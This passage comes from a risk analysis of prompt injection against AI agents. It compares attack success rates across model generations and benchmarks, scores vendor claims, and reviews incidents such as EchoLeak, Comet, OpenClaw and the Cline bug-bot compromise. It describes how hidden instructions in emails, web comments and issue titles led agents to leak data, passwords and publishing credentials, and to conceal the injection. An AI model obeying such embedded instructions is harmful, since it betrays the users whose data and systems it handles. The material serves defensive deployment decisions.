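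An outside benchmark showed almost no progress. Schneier quotes results that Anthropic published for a Gray Swan test of indirect injection, in which attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% of the time against its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and one benchmark isn't conclusive. But the result is what we would expect if the model had learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks much better than other people's, as the work on image recognition suggested it might.

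Training on more attacks may not make agents resist prompt injection better. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may contain the same attack thousands of times. OpenAI tries to avoid this repetition by varying the defenders and the scenarios. Testing with an attacker that had no part in the training would show whether this works.

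The gap between direct and indirect attacks remained in October. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, failing about once in 10,000 attempts. It resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, failing about once in 35. If the email company's 200 hostile messages a month were as effective as OpenAI's test attacks, nearly six would succeed. Most strangers' emails are probably much weaker, but the company would be wrong to plan around the 99.99% figure, which covers only direct attacks.

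### Whether a cure is possible

Schneier takes it as known that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general. A reader of his blog objected that the paper he linked to doesn't prove this, since it deals with jailbreaks. The reader accepted that it may always be possible to confuse a model that takes in everything as one stream of tokens, but thought other architectures seemed possible.

Another reader replied, drawing on communication theory, that two parties who share some knowledge can always hide a message from a third party who lacks it. An attacker may therefore be able to write a text with a hidden message that the model can decode but a screening program between them cannot. This is a good reason to doubt that any filter will catch everything. It is a weaker objection to a model that decodes the hidden message but does not treat it as an instruction.

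Wallace and colleagues had suggested a step towards such a model in 2024. Inside a language model, each token becomes a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers could give text from each source its own type of embedding, so that a stranger's email would carry a mark that the stranger couldn't forge by typing. Wallace and colleagues left this for future work, and the improvements that OpenAI and Anthropic have announced since came from training and safeguards. At the Infosecurity Europe conference in June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" of generative AI's architecture (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models, which also suggests a shared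 weakness rather than a series of separate mistakes.

Marking the text wouldn't be enough for the email company, though. Unlike a database, its agent has to decide whether what a customer writes is a reasonable request. "Please send the invoice again, to our new address" is both data and an instruction, and the company wants the agent to act on it if the customer is genuine. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never followed lower-ranked instructions could prevent injections but would be much less useful. Many of the attacks that got past the screening programs in Nasr and colleagues' tests neither looked harmful nor openly contradicted the user's instructions.

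A cure therefore seems more likely for some jobs than for others. An agent that only summarises or translates a text never needs to follow instructions in it, so an architecture that kept the text separate from the agent's own instructions could in principle make it safe from hijacking. An agent that acts on strangers' requests will receive some dishonest ones, as human employees do. Schneier's claim is stronger for agents that act on requests, and the reader's objection is stronger for those that only summarise or translate. Neither gives the email company a reason to expect a cure within its 24 months.

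### Scoring the statements

In the summer of 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). That September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol".

| Statement | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2024: the hierarchy will prevent the "ignore previous instructions" trick | Failed; people found ways around it almost immediately |
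| OpenAI, October 2025: users should be able to trust the agent like a careful colleague | Too vague; no date and no test |
| Anthropic, November 2025: Opus 4.5 is harder to trick than any other frontier model | Met |
| Anthropic, November 2025: people outperform automated attackers | Right at the time, out of date by July 2026 |
| OpenAI, December 2025: prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved | Right so far |
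| OpenAI, December 2025: Atlas will become meaningfully more secure with every iteration | Too vague; "meaningfully" could mean anything |
| OpenAI, July 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol is its most robust model so far | Met on its own tests, only just on an outside one |
| Anthropic, July 2026: Opus 5 is its least injectable model so far | Met on one test, failed on another |
| OpenAI, September 2026: GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol | Too vague; "significantly" has no number attached |

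The first score is a little harsh if Godement meant only the exact words of the trick, but a protection that fails when someone rephrases the attack is of little use. Opus 5 gets a mixed score because it did best of all models on the Gray Swan test but worse than a smaller Anthropic model, Sonnet 5, in browser tests without added safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* puts Sonnet 5's rate at 0.93%, against 3.7% for Opus 5. The headline refers to the zero rate Anthropic measured with safeguards in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, that result would be compatible with a weakness in up to 2.3% of such situations.

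The vendors' warnings have proved more accurate than their promises. Their comparisons between models were mostly right too, but a company can correctly call a new model its most robust yet whether the improvement is large or negligible. Anthropic said this of Opus 5, and OpenAI said it of GPT-5.6 Sol. On the Gray Swan test, Anthropic cut the success rate of a single attempt from 0.5% with Opus 4.8 to 0.2% with Opus 5, the same improvement that the email company hopes for in its good case. OpenAI's improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol was much closer to the bad case, in which the next model is no more robust than the old one.

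The email company could plan around a statement that gave a date, a type of attacker, a number of attempts and a success rate. For example, a developer might say that by June, an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts will succeed in fewer than 5% of email scenarios with the standard safeguards on. None of the statements in the table is nearly that specific, so the company would have to ask a developer for such a statement or run the test itself.

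## Attack success across model generations

The email company could collect the attack success rates that developers have published for successive models and extend the trend to the next release, instead of relying on developers' statements. Anthropic publishes the most figures, so most of the series below comes from Claude models.

### Browser agents since 2025

The series starts with *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Anthropic's August 2025 report on a browser extension that lets Claude read web pages and click for the user. Anthropic ran 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios and reported that attacks succeeded in 23.6% of tests without safeguards and 11.2% with them.

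In November, Anthropic compared a new version of the extension with the original. This time it used an automated attacker that tried and combined many known techniques. The attacker succeeded about 1% of the time against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* gives the same figure. The 2026 rows come from two of Anthropic's system cards.

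| Published | System | Test | No safeguards | Strongest safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Chrome pilot | 123 cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker | 8.0% | About 1% |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 129 scenarios | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | 129 scenarios | 3.70% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 110 scenarios | 2.64% | 0% |

With safeguards, the attack success rate falls steadily across model generations. Without them, it rises and falls, and is four times as high for Opus 4.8 as for the older Opus 4.5. These swings are probably due more to the tests than to the models, because Anthropic changed the attacks each time. In 2026 it also picked only scenarios in which the model was certain to come across the attack.

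The relevant column depends on what the company buys. Anthropic ran the 2026 tests in Claude Cowork, which always has some safeguards on, so Cowork customers don't face the rates in the fourth column. A company that builds its own agent on the model without those safeguards might face them.

### Four models on the same tests

Comparisons within one system card are safer. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports the same tests for four of the company's models on several surfaces, or kinds of environment an agent works in. The agent works on software in the coding tests, operates a screen with a mouse and keyboard in the computer use tests, and reads and clicks through web pages in the browser tests.

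The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded with extended thinking on. Only the fifth column gives results with added safeguards. The last column shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts on a benchmark run by Gray Swan.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser | Browser, strongest safeguards | Gray Swan, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% | 0.08% | 5.5% |
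| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% | 0% | 2.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% | 0% | 5.9% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% | 0% | 2.0% |

Attacks succeeded much less often against Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8 on every surface, but the size of the improvement varied. The attack success rate was about 13 times lower in coding and computer use, 8.5 times lower in the browser, and less than three times lower on the Gray Swan benchmark.

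No model was best at everything. Anthropic had reported in June that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. The model also did very well in coding, but in the browser it was almost as easy to hijack as Opus 4.8. A company that picked it for a browser agent because of its benchmark score would have chosen badly, at least if it used the model without safeguards.

A newer model can also be less robust than an older one. Attacks succeeded more often against Opus 5 than against the smaller Sonnet 5 in both the browser and coding, so success rates fell on every surface only for a company that stayed within the Opus line.

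Settings matter almost as much as the choice of model. With extended thinking off, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded much more often in coding (17.44%) and much less often in the browser (17.8%). Anthropic's safeguard probes cut Opus 4.8's attack success rate by 70% in coding, to 2.09%, but by only 28% in computer use, to 5.11%.

### An old model behind the new one

On 1 September, less than six weeks later, Anthropic published new figures in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. Gray Swan had meanwhile built a stronger version of Shade, its automated attacker for coding tests, by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows results for both versions, again with thinking on and without added protection against prompt injection.

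| Model | Coding, old attacker | Coding, new attacker | Computer use | Browser | Gray Swan, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 2.50% | 6.04% | 6.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 2.25% | 0.28% | not reported |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 0.18% | 2.09% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 0.07% | 2.64% | 1.0% |

The old attacker succeeded in 0.56% of its coding attempts against Opus 5 in July and 2.68% in September, on the same 40 scenarios. The rate rose because for the September tests Anthropic switched on a classifier that detects hacking-related requests and passes them to the older Opus 4.8, not because Opus 5 had become less robust. Customers get this arrangement too. In the September test, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5 and 95% of those sent to Fable 5.1.

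The coding figures for Fable 5.1 mostly describe Opus 4.8, which answered some of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. When Fable 5.1 answered, the old attacker succeeded in none of 369 requests and the new attacker in none of 2,826. The new attacker succeeded about 88% of the time when Opus 4.8 answered. The same happened on a smaller scale in the browser, where Opus 4.8 answered in 20 of the 29 successful attacks attributed to Fable 5.1.

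A company that waits for a more robust model may pay for the new one and still have the old one answer some of its requests. A safeguard against hacking made the system more vulnerable to another kind of misuse. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

Fable 5.1 may not be immune on its own. The classifier doesn't pick requests at random, and the ones it leaves to Fable 5.1 may contain weaker attacks. Even if they were a random sample, no successes in 2,826 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.1%.

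The email company would probably be affected less than a software company. On the Gray Swan benchmark, about half of the coding runs went to Opus 4.8, but fewer than 10% did in computer use or tool use. Tool use, where the agent calls a service directly, is the closest match to an email agent with access to a mailbox. Attackers with 15 attempts had a success rate of 0.0% against Fable 5.1 in tool use, compared with 0.3% in coding and 4.1% in computer use. If the company can connect the agent to its mailbox as a tool, it should do that rather than have the agent click through a webmail page.

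### OpenAI's models

A newer model can be much more vulnerable to injections than its predecessor. OpenAI scores how well its models resist injections that arrive through connectors, which link a model to outside services such as a mailbox. This is the test closest to the email company's own use. GPT-5.4 scored 0.998 in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 seven weeks later, so the failure rate rose about 18-fold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. A company that waited from March to April for a safer model would have been more exposed to these attacks when it deployed GPT-5.5.

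The Gray Swan benchmark allows a comparison between developers. In July it consisted of 28 scenarios in which an attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as by stealing or deleting data or triggering an unintended payment. Gray Swan built it with other model developers and government institutes in Britain and the United States. It used 1,130 attacks that people had submitted in competitions and that worked on several models.

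| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Terra and Luna are less capable variants of GPT-5.6. A company that had waited for GPT-5.6 and then picked Luna would have had a model with twice the attack success rate of GPT-5.5.

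A company that follows only one developer would overlook another option in the table, which is to switch developers. For a company running GPT-5.5 in June, waiting for GPT-5.6 Sol would have lowered its attack success rate on this benchmark by 4%, while switching to Opus 4.8, which was already on sale, would have lowered it by 74%. Switching also has an upgrade cost, probably a higher one than moving to the next version of the same model, but the company doesn't have to guess whether the better model will arrive.

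These results come from Anthropic, and the comparison isn't quite even. Competitors' models may have had safeguards that the Claude models lacked, which would favour the competitors. On the other hand, the benchmark's attacks came from competitions, and the models targeted there do worse because people fitted their attacks to them. Anthropic acknowledged this in September and dropped those models from its results, but the gap remained. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2%, and most had rates between 24% and 53%.

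Results from Gray Swan's public competition, which had 464 participants, support the same conclusion. Attackers succeeded in 3.2% of all attempts (8,648 times), but their success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17 times their rate against Claude Opus 4.5. That difference is larger than nearly all those between successive generations.

OpenAI's data is sparser after July because its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra gives no rate for prompt injection. GPT-6 Sol followed in October with a failure rate of 2.87% on indirect attacks. If OpenAI used a test similar to the one for connectors, GPT-6 Sol did slightly better than GPT-5.5 but far worse than GPT-5.4.

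### What repeated attempts add

Gray Swan's attackers succeeded in 3.1% of single attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had the same independent chance *q* of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. For 15 attempts at 3.1%, that is 1 − 0.969^15, or about 38%, compared with a measured rate of 20.0%.

Other models show the same pattern. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures for computer use come from VentureBeat.

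| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5 (September) | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |

The formula gives too high a result because successes cluster in some of the tasks, as they did in Anthropic's coding test of Opus 5. A simple model that fits the numbers well assumes that a share *f* of tasks is weak, that each attempt on a weak task succeeds with probability *q*, and that attempts on all other tasks fail. For Opus 4.5, the results for one and ten attempts imply that *f* is about 61% and *q* is about 7.7%. After 100 attempts, attackers should then have succeeded in almost all of the weak tasks, or 61% of the total, which is close to the measured rate of 63%.

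For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same calculation gives 22% weak tasks, with a success rate of 14% per attempt on each. If companies each received 200 hostile messages a month that were as effective as Gray Swan's attacks, they would average 200 × 3.1%, or about six successful attacks a month, regardless of this split. But a company whose task was weak would suffer about 28 a month, while one whose task was strong would suffer almost none.

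That makes a pilot more valuable. If the company's task were weak in this sense, 20 hostile test messages would reveal it about 95% of the time, whereas telling a rate of 0.25% from one of 0.75% would take thousands.

Persistent attackers could succeed more often than these measurements suggest, for two reasons. Gray Swan's benchmark uses a fixed collection of attacks rather than an attacker who adapts, and an email agent replies, which allows the longer exchanges that Irarrázaval considered more dangerous. Cisco's *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) tested single messages and longer conversations against eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. The conversations succeeded between 26% and 93% of the time, depending on the model, or two to ten times as often as single messages. Conversations probably also work better than single messages against an email agent, but the percentages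 don't carry over, because these attackers were users talking to the model directly and the models are now old.

### A forecast for the next model

The email company can estimate how much more robust the next model is likely to be. The best evidence is how each new model compared with its predecessor in the same line, on the same test, without added safeguards. The table gives the new attack success rate as a fraction of the old one, so 0.08 means the rate fell by 92%. The Gray Swan figures are for 15 attempts.

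| Change of model | Coding | Computer use | Browser | Gray Swan | Connectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.36 | – |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 0.95 (old attacker), 0.65 (new) | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.15 | – |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | – | – | – | – | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | – | 0.96 | – |

The middle one of these 11 results is 0.36, and the middle half runs from 0.08 to 0.95. Applied to the company's original figures, with a success rate of 0.5% today, this gives the following forecast:

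| Outcome for the next model | Success rate | Successful attacks per month | Monthly net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result in the table | 0.01% | 0.03 | $48,900 |
| Lower end of the middle half | 0.04% | 0.08 | $46,800 |
| Middle result | 0.18% | 0.36 | $35,500 |
| Upper end of the middle half | 0.48% | 0.95 | $11,800 |
| Worst result in the table | 9.25% | 18.5 | −$690,000 |

The median result is close to the company's good case, and the 75th percentile is close to its bad case. So even typical outcomes range from a nearly harmless agent to no real change.

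The worst result, an increase by a factor of 18, looks more alarming than it is because GPT-5.4 had hardly any failures and the rise was 3.5 percentage points. A company that tested the new model before installing it would also refuse it. But a company whose provider switched it to the new model automatically could suffer losses before it noticed.

The rate fell by at least 60%, as in the company's good case, in 6 of the 11 results. That is 55%, slightly below the 60% chance the company assumed. But the 11 results come from only four releases, and nine of them come from two. Opus 5 reached the good case on all four of its tests, Fable 5.1 on two of five, and the two OpenAI models on none. If each release counts equally, the average is 35%, or 70% for Anthropic's releases alone.

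The cost of an upgrade determines whether this range matters. By the earlier calculation, a company facing a $200,000 upgrade should wait if the chance of a better model is above 22%, and one facing a $150,000 upgrade should wait if it is above 31%. The whole range is above both thresholds, so the company should wait whichever forecast in the range is right. At $100,000 the threshold is 50%, so the decision depends on whether the company expects its developer to behave more like Anthropic or more like OpenAI.

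Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after the last of these figures. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Anthropic's more precise *System Card* (2026) for the model reports similar or better results on every injection test. That fits the forecast, though the forecast is so wide that few results would contradict it. "Similar" suggests that some results were near the company's bad case.

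According to the same card, Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists pasted text in user messages as something the model handles differently from Opus 5. A company whose software pastes each email into the user's message should test that setup separately, whatever the overall attack success rates are.

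The next release may also be cheaper rather than stronger. In October, Anthropic released Haiku 5.5, which costs 90% less than Haiku 4.5 for most requests. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On Gray Swan's benchmark, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly because of computer use. Its lower price might well make it the better buy for an agent that reads hundreds of emails a day through a mailbox tool, but the forecast above doesn't cover price changes.

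### Why the scores may mislead

The forecast compares models only on the same version of a test, because the tests keep changing. Gray Swan's benchmark grew from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks in July to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks in September. On the September test, the attack success rate was 4.8% for Opus 5 and 1.0% for Fable 5.1, an almost fivefold improvement. Comparing Fable 5.1's September rate with Opus 5's July rate of 2.0% would make the improvement look only twofold.

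A company can try to compare attack success rates from two different tests by using models that appear in both. Opus 5's rate on the Gray Swan benchmark rose by a factor of 2.4 between the July and September tests. Fable 5's rate rose by a factor of 2.3, based on the July rate of 2.8% given by The Decoder. Scaling Opus 4.8's July rate by a similar factor suggests that it would have had a rate of about 13% on the September test, about 13 times Fable 5.1's rate.

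Attack success rates from the older browser test can't be converted to the newer one with a single factor. When Anthropic went from 129 scenarios to 110, Opus 5's rate fell to 56% of its earlier value and Sonnet 5's to 30%. Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with more safeguards against misuse, had a rate of 6.04% in September, about a fifth of Mythos 5's 29.7% in July. These ratios vary too much to estimate what Opus 4.8 would have scored on the newer test.

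The attackers are a bigger problem for comparing generations than the scenarios are. Shade learned its coding attacks on earlier Claude models, and Anthropic found its September browser attacks by testing Opus 4.7. These attacks should work best on the models they were developed on and on close relatives such as Opus 4.8, and less well on a new generation. Some of the fall in attack success from one generation to the next may therefore last only until attackers catch up, as happens with new software.

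The new version of Shade shows how quickly attackers can catch up. It raised the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93% on the same 40 scenarios, with at least one success in each. A company relying on the first figure would have underestimated the success rate by a factor of 34, even though the model hadn't changed. Anthropic calls this a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to do as well, but that is less reassuring for a company that an attacker has singled out.

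With probes on, the new attacker succeeded in 12.80% of attempts against Fable 5.1, 15.76% against Sonnet 5 and 18.21% against Opus 5. Without probes, the rates ranged from 19% to 91%. The choice among these models therefore matters less to a company that uses safeguards, and the company can learn little from a ranking of models tested without them.

Gray Swan found that its July tests of the newest Claude models "without thinking" had run with thinking on, because a default setting had changed. For Opus 5 in computer use, the corrected attack success rate without thinking was 3.57%, about nine times the reported 0.39%. Anyone who relied on the July figure when turning thinking off to save money underestimated the risk of hijacking.

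Low rates are also based on very few successful attacks. Opus 5's July rate of 0.54% in computer use comes from about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of computer tasks, the share of tasks with a weakness could be anywhere between 0.2% and 34%. Fable 5.1's single-attempt rate on the Gray Swan benchmark comes from five successes in 7,124 runs. Allowing only for chance, the email company's 200 messages a month could lead to anything from one successful attack every three months to one every 22 months.

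Developers also choose which tests to publish. Anthropic retired an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models were at or near the maximum score. That was sensible, but it ended one of the longer series of results a deployer could have used. Earlier system cards included a bug bounty, in which people attacked the newest model directly for rewards. A bounty would have avoided the problem of attackers trained on old models, but Anthropic hadn't finished setting one up for Opus 5 when it released the model. OpenAI, to its credit, published a bad result for connectors, but it gave no number for the improvement it announced with Astra.

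The email company can avoid some of these problems by running a small test. It could write 30 or 40 scenarios based on its real mail, keep them private, and run them on each new model with the safeguards it uses. Whenever it finds better attacks, it should try them on the old model too. If both models do worse, the attackers have improved, and waiting for this release would not have helped much. If only the old model does worse, the new one has the added robustness the company was waiting for.

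## Products released while the weakness was open

Attack success rates come from tests, so they don't measure real losses. To estimate the harm from deploying early, the email company also needs to know what people have lost by using AI assistants vulnerable to prompt injection. Several such products have been on the market long enough to give some idea.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In November 2023, Microsoft began selling large customers Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches a company's emails and files and answers employees' questions about them. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) recounts that researchers had shown earlier in 2023 that hidden text on a web page could make a chatbot override its rules. Despite this, more than 10,000 businesses had bought Copilot by mid-2024.

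In January 2025 Aim Labs, a security research team, found that an outsider could steal data from a company that used Copilot by sending it one email. The email looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, it read the email along with the company's own files, followed the instructions, and put confidential data into a request that reached the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything. The attack got past a classifier meant to detect prompt injections, a filter on links, and a list of permitted websites.

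Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. About four months later, in May, Microsoft changed the service on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The details came out on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database listed it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

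Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone used prompt injection to take data from an AI product in commercial use. But the only people known to have done it were researchers. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that, according to Microsoft, attackers had not reached any sensitive customer data. A company that waited for the fix before buying Copilot would have gone without it for 18 months after its launch and, as far as anyone knows, avoided no loss from this flaw.

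### Comet, Atlas and Gartner's advice

AI browsers came next. Their agents can read pages and act on them for the user, often while the user is logged in to email or a bank. Perplexity released Comet in July 2025 and OpenAI released Atlas in October, according to Forcepoint's *Gartner Recommends Blocking AI Browsers*.

Within about a month of the release of Perplexity's Comet browser, researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, found a serious flaw. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, describes an attack in which a user asks Comet to summarise a Reddit page that contains a hidden comment. Comet follows the instructions in the comment, reads a one-time password from the user's Gmail and posts it where the attacker can see it. Brave reported the flaw on 25 July. Perplexity had a first fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. By 13 August the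 flaw seemed to be fixed. Brave published the details a week later, then found in further testing that similar attacks still worked.

More findings followed in the autumn. PPC Land reports that on 1 October Brave found a way to hide instructions in images, and that Perplexity allegedly dismissed other researchers' reports as having "no security impact". All of these were demonstrations. Perplexity said it knew of no data that anyone had taken, according to Particle.news' *Brave Says Perplexity's Comet Still Vulnerable to Prompt Injection After Patch*.

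When OpenAI launched Atlas, it called prompt injection an unsolved problem, and people demonstrated attacks on the browser within days. Fortune describes one that used a button on a web page to change the contents of the user's clipboard. The security firm Trail of Bits later got several AI browsers to spread false information and leak data from one website to another. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI's AI Atlas Browser Discontinued After Less Than a Year* (2026) says vulnerabilities "plagued Atlas for its short lifespan", but its examples are researchers' work, not thefts from users.

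In December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised companies to block all AI browsers until they could manage the risks adequately. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reports that Gartner's concerns included prompt injection, agents that make expensive purchasing mistakes, and employees who let the browser complete their security training. The last two problems would remain even if a browser resisted every injection.

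Gartner expected that understanding the risks would take years, not months, and thought it unlikely that anyone would eliminate them all (Thurrott's *Gartner*). For a company that plans 24 months ahead, that amounts to advice never to deploy. Gartner also didn't specify a test that a browser could pass to end the wait. It doesn't seem to have revised the advice since, and Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma Browser* (2026), which promotes the company's own secure browser, still cited it in March.

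### OpenClaw

Perplexity and OpenAI ran the services behind their browsers and could change them for everyone. OpenClaw, by contrast, is free software that people install on their own computers, where it can run commands, read files and answer messages. It appeared in late 2025 as Clawdbot, was briefly called Moltbot, and became very popular in January 2026. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that more than 1.5 million such agents were registered on a social network for them in under a week.

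By then the danger was well known. In February MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attack methods, described four OpenClaw cases from the ten days starting 25 January, all found by researchers. Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of control panels open to the internet. According to the news site 404 Media, he also uploaded an add-on, or "skill", that displayed a harmless message, to show how easily one could carry harmful code. Another researcher found that clicking one bad link could give an attacker control of the user's whole computer, and the security firm HiddenLayer took over an agent through a web page. The blog post *OpenClaw's Security Nightmare* (Intelligibberish, 2026) reports that OpenClaw's developers released a fix for the link flaw on 30 January, before the details became public.

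Criminals also distributed harmful skills for OpenClaw. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 230 between 27 January and 1 February, many disguised as tools for trading cryptocurrency. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1368*, the security firm Bitdefender judged about 17% of the skills in a February sample to be malicious. Some collected private keys and sent them away. People very probably lost money or passwords, but nobody seems to have counted the victims.

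A more robust model would have prevented only some of OpenClaw's problems. Many of the harmful skills worked by persuading a person to install something, and the open control panels resulted from bad default settings. A company that waited for a model with a lower attack success rate but installed OpenClaw with the same settings and skills would have had most of the same problems.

### An injection with real victims

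The clearest case of prompt injection reaching ordinary users involves Cline, a popular coding assistant. Its developers used an AI bot to sort bug reports. An attacker put an instruction in the title of a report, the bot followed it, and the attacker obtained the credential that Cline's developers used to publish new versions. On 17 February 2026 the attacker published a version that also installed OpenClaw on users' computers without asking them.

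LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in eight hours. The number of people affected may be lower, since automated systems download software too. Cline saw no malicious behaviour from the altered version, according to The Hacker News (2026), so the known harm was an unwanted program and the time spent removing it. But the attacker could have put almost anything in that version, including the password-stealing software that was spreading through OpenClaw skills in the same weeks.

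The incident was also avoidable. A researcher had reported the flaw, but Cline didn't deal with the report promptly (Willison, 2026). After the attack, its developers took steps that didn't require a new model. They removed the bot, cancelled the stolen credential and changed how they publish new versions, as SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* explains.

| Product | Released | Flaw | Fix | Known losses |
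|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | November 2023 | EchoLeak, reported January 2025 | May 2025 | None |
| Comet | July 2025 | Hidden text on web pages, reported 25 July 2025 | 27 July 2025, but still incomplete after 20 August | None |
| Atlas | October 2025 | Several, shown within days | Repeated updates until OpenAI retired it in August 2026 | None |
| OpenClaw | Late 2025 | Takeover through a link, early 2026 | 30 January 2026 | None known from this flaw; an unknown number from harmful skills |
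| Cline's bug-sorting bot | Not known | Instructions in bug reports | After the attack of 17 February 2026 | About 4,000 downloads of an altered version |

### What missing reports are worth

The last column could be nearly empty because few people lost anything or because nobody noticed. The email used in EchoLeak included an instruction that Copilot not mention it, so an employee would at most have seen what looked like a broken image. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's research agent that worked every time in the researchers' tests. ShadowLeak sent the stolen data out from OpenAI's servers, so the theft might not have appeared in the victim company's own logs.

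A statement that a flaw was never exploited is therefore more reliable from some sources than from others. Microsoft runs Copilot and could search its own records for signs of EchoLeak, although it had an interest in finding none. Nobody can do the same for OpenClaw, because it runs on users' own machines. Losses may also be low partly because the products had few users. Palo Alto Networks thinks news of security flaws slowed companies' adoption of AI browsers (*AI and the New Browser Security Landscape*).

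Counts can also overstate harm. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026), an AI-written entry, treats 1,800 exposed copies of OpenClaw as an incident with actual harm. Another count, which Securonix cites, found more than 30,000 exposed copies over 13 days. An exposed copy is one that an attacker could reach, and neither count measures how many copies attackers did reach.

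Even so, the lack of reports is some evidence of how often thefts happened. Suppose 10,000 businesses used Copilot for the year before EchoLeak became public, and each suffered one successful injection a month, as the email company expects for its own agent. If one in 1,000 of the resulting 120,000 thefts had become public, there would have been about 120 reports. Reddy and Gujral say there were no confirmed real-world breaches in that time. At that rate of disclosure, an absence of reports would be plausible only if there were fewer than about 3,000 thefts, which is one per business every 40 months.

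So the company's assumption of one successful attack a month looks too high for a typical Copilot customer in 2024 and 2025. It may not be too high for an agent that answers strangers' email in 2026, because criminals now write phishing messages for AI assistants as well as for people.

This calculation treats the 10,000 businesses as separate trials, but they all ran the same software with the same flaw. If criminals had found EchoLeak before Aim Labs did, they could have stolen from a great many of them in the same week, so a year without incidents is decent evidence against frequent small losses but hardly any evidence against a rare, very large one.

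### Six thousand failed attempts

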